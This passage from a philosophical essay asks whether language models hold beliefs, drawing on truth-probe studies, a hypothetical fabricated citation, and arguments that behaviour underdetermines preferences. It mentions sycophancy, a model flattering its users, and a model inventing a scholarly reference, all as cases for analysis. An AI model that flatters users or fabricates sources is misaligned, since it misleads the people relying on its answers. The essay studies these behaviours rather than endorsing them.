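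The scores recovered in the middle layers. To explain this, the researchers compared a direction that reverses when a statement is negated with one that stays the same. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the stable one about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the stable direction explained more. So the probes in the early layers had found something that matches truth only in affirmative statements, and a researcher who never tested them on negated statements would have mistaken it for belief.

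The probes were reliable mainly where the model only had to recall facts, and less so where it had to calculate or count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." In these harder cases, the model may have had no belief for the probes to detect. Similarly, someone who glances at (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 has no opinion about it until she has done the sum, so an interpreter who finds no opinion before then hasn't missed anything. Telling the model to judge whether statements were correct also changed the directions and sometimes helped probes generalise to factual sentences.

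*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of material it was trained on. But a probe trained on one dataset about lying scored about 0.28 on a collection covering several other types of truth, so it was wrong much more often than right. Probes trained on sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, also failed to transfer to that collection.

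A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so some direction fits the whole range of material, as uniformity requires. This result is weaker evidence that the same direction would work on kinds of material absent from the probe's training data, where we most want to use it. The directions for sycophancy and the other types of truth were also more similar in models that hadn't yet been further trained as chatbots. If these directions represent beliefs, that training may have changed how a model represents them as well as what it says.

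### An invented article

Suppose a user asks a model for evidence that Dedekind stated the axioms of arithmetic before Peano. The model recommends a nonexistent 1987 article by R. Moretti and cites a real journal, with a volume and page numbers.

One interpretation is that the model falsely believes that Moretti wrote the article. Chalmers thinks that a model that keeps giving the same wrong answer probably has a false belief, but that if the answer changes with the wording of the question, the model may be making different judgements at different times without any stable belief. So if the model names Moretti in each of ten new conversations, that supports the first interpretation. If it names Moretti, then Keller, then Adeyemi, there is no single article that it believes in.

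The second interpretation is that the model produced a wild token. Perhaps one of its internal states normally occurs when a text concerns a real publication, and this time the user's request triggered it. A wild token can also be a mistake, as it was with the fox, so the first two interpretations are compatible. They differ if the request worked like the question about Fido, because the model would then have activated a state with a content but not judged that the article exists.

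We would need a reason to say that this state stands for real publications rather than for publications that are either real or merely plausible. Fodor's answer would depend on which causal link relies on the other, and researchers could try to test this in a model. They could retrain one copy until invented articles no longer triggered the state, and check whether real ones still did. They could then try the reverse with another copy. They would still have to decide which changes to the model counted as small, a problem Fodor already faced in the case of foxes.

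According to the third interpretation, the model has no belief about the article and has only completed a familiar pattern of surname, year, title and journal. Friedman and Duede cite work that treats such inventions as confabulation, in which a speaker fills gaps to keep a story coherent. This doesn't by itself rule out belief, because people who confabulate often believe what they say. Friedman and Duede also suggest that a model might *accept* things without believing them, which means treating them as good enough to act on, as a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, whereas belief is supposed to respond only to evidence.

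The table shows what we might expect on each interpretation. Its entries for the wild token apply to a model that hasn't judged that the article exists.

| Test | False belief | Wild token | No belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in new conversations, using different words | Moretti's article keeps coming back | It comes back only with wording that triggers the state | The article changes each time |
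| Say that a false reference would cost the user her job | The model still recommends it | No clear prediction | The model drops it, if it had only accepted it |
| Look inside the model | The state that marks established facts elsewhere occurs and affects the answer | A state linked to real publications occurs, but not the one that marks established facts | Neither state occurs |

None of these tests is decisive. A model partly selects its words at random, so researchers should also check how probable "Moretti" was each time. If its probability was 90 per cent, an occasional "Keller" would mean little. A model that drops the article when the stakes rise may have believed it existed, but with only moderate confidence. The third test needs a probe that works on bibliographies, and a probe trained on cities may not work on them.

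### What behaviour leaves open

The first two tests also assume that a model acts sensibly on its beliefs. If it recommended only articles it believed to be fake, its preference for Moretti would be evidence of the opposite belief. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, proves a related result about preferences. They were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching what they do.

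Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish an agent's reward, which measures how much it wants each outcome, from its planner, which turns those wants into actions. Together they determine the agent's policy, which is what it would do in every situation. An observer sees the policy and has to infer the reward and planner from it.

Suppose a woman always takes the stairs. She may value the stairs at 3 and the lift at 1, and choose the option she values more. Or she may value them at −3 and −1, and choose the one she values less. She may also value both at 0 and take the stairs regardless. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, and we could construct similar ones for every choice she would make, so watching her for longer won't tell us which is correct.

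The observer cannot find out what she wants by choosing the simplest explanation. The second explanation is the first with two things reversed, so it is hardly more complicated, and the third adds little to the fact that she takes the stairs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that perverse explanations like these are always about as simple as the simplest explanation. A true account of a human being, including her biases and conflicting wishes, may be more complicated than any of them. The observer therefore needs an assumption about how rational she is, and neither her behaviour nor a preference for simplicity supplies one.

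It doesn't follow that the woman has no definite preferences. The observer may have evidence about her brain, or good reason to assume that people are fairly rational. Charity is an assumption of this kind. If Chalmers is right that pursuing what one desires is part of what desire is, nobody could always choose what she wanted least. But this rules out only complete reversals. Someone who buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke, or may want to stop and lack the willpower. Similarly, a model that flatters its users may have the goal of pleasing them, or the goal of informing them but pursue it badly.

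The result isn't about belief either, but we can construct a similar case that is. Suppose Sally wants to avoid the rock, believes it will hit her only if she moves, and always does what she thinks will frustrate her desires. She will move, just as she would if she were sensible and had the opposite belief. Karl's bubble had already shown that behaviour can fail to determine what a subject believes, even if the subject is perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion about simplicity, however, concerns rewards and planners, and extending it to beliefs would take a further proof.

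Later researchers have looked for assumptions weak enough to be plausible. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases of simulated agents from data. They still had to assume either that they knew what the agents wanted in some tasks or that the agents were close to rational, and their results were mixed.

### Internals or behaviour first

If behaviour leaves so much open, it makes sense to rely more on evidence from inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein consider five conditions from theories of representation, which require that internal states carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in familiar kinds of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. They are less confident that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires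 require. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive, so they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires.

The case that language models have internal representations is stronger than the case that those representations have any particular content. Millikan and Neander agreed that the frog's state represented something but disagreed about what. A model's state could likewise count as a representation under two theories but have a different content under each. It might represent Peano's achievements under one theory and what textbooks say about them under the other.

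Friedman and Duede think researchers should begin with behaviour. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, in which nobody who studied an ostrich feather by itself would discover that birds fly. We have to see birds flying before we can ask what feathers contribute. For a language model, the equivalent of flight is conversation. They propose changing the model's training or standing instructions, its prompt, its tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can use, and then observing what it does.

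Friedman and Duede's best argument is that today's probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. A probe also couldn't easily reveal that a model's beliefs were fragmented, with different beliefs active in different contexts. We have to compare contexts to find out either. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what an agent would do in every context, and she still can't work out what it wants without assuming something about its rationality. Friedman and Duede can answer that we don't need to know what a model believes to learn when it will invent a source. That is a good answer for someone deciding whether to trust the model, but it doesn't tell us whether the model believed Moretti's article existed.

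In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare the puzzle of impressive models that seem to behave irrationally with the one social scientists face when people in another culture do something strange. They recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists have developed, which they think help us recognise when it is appropriate to call behaviour irrational and better to explain it in non-rational terms.

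Quine's translator concluded that his translation was wrong because a whole people was unlikely to make an elementary mistake in logic. We have less reason to expect that tasks easy for people will be easy for models. Some models that could write competent essays have miscounted the letters in a short word. These models receive text in pieces, not letter by letter. This explains the mistake without citing any reasons the model might have had, such as the strange belief about spelling that a charitable interpreter could attribute to it.

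The same kind of explanation may account for the invented article. If the pattern of surname, year and journal explains everything the model later writes about Moretti, ascribing to the model a belief that the article exists explains nothing further. But if the model used a search tool to look for the article under Moretti's name, found nothing, and suggested that the catalogue was incomplete, the belief would explain behaviour that the citation pattern doesn't.
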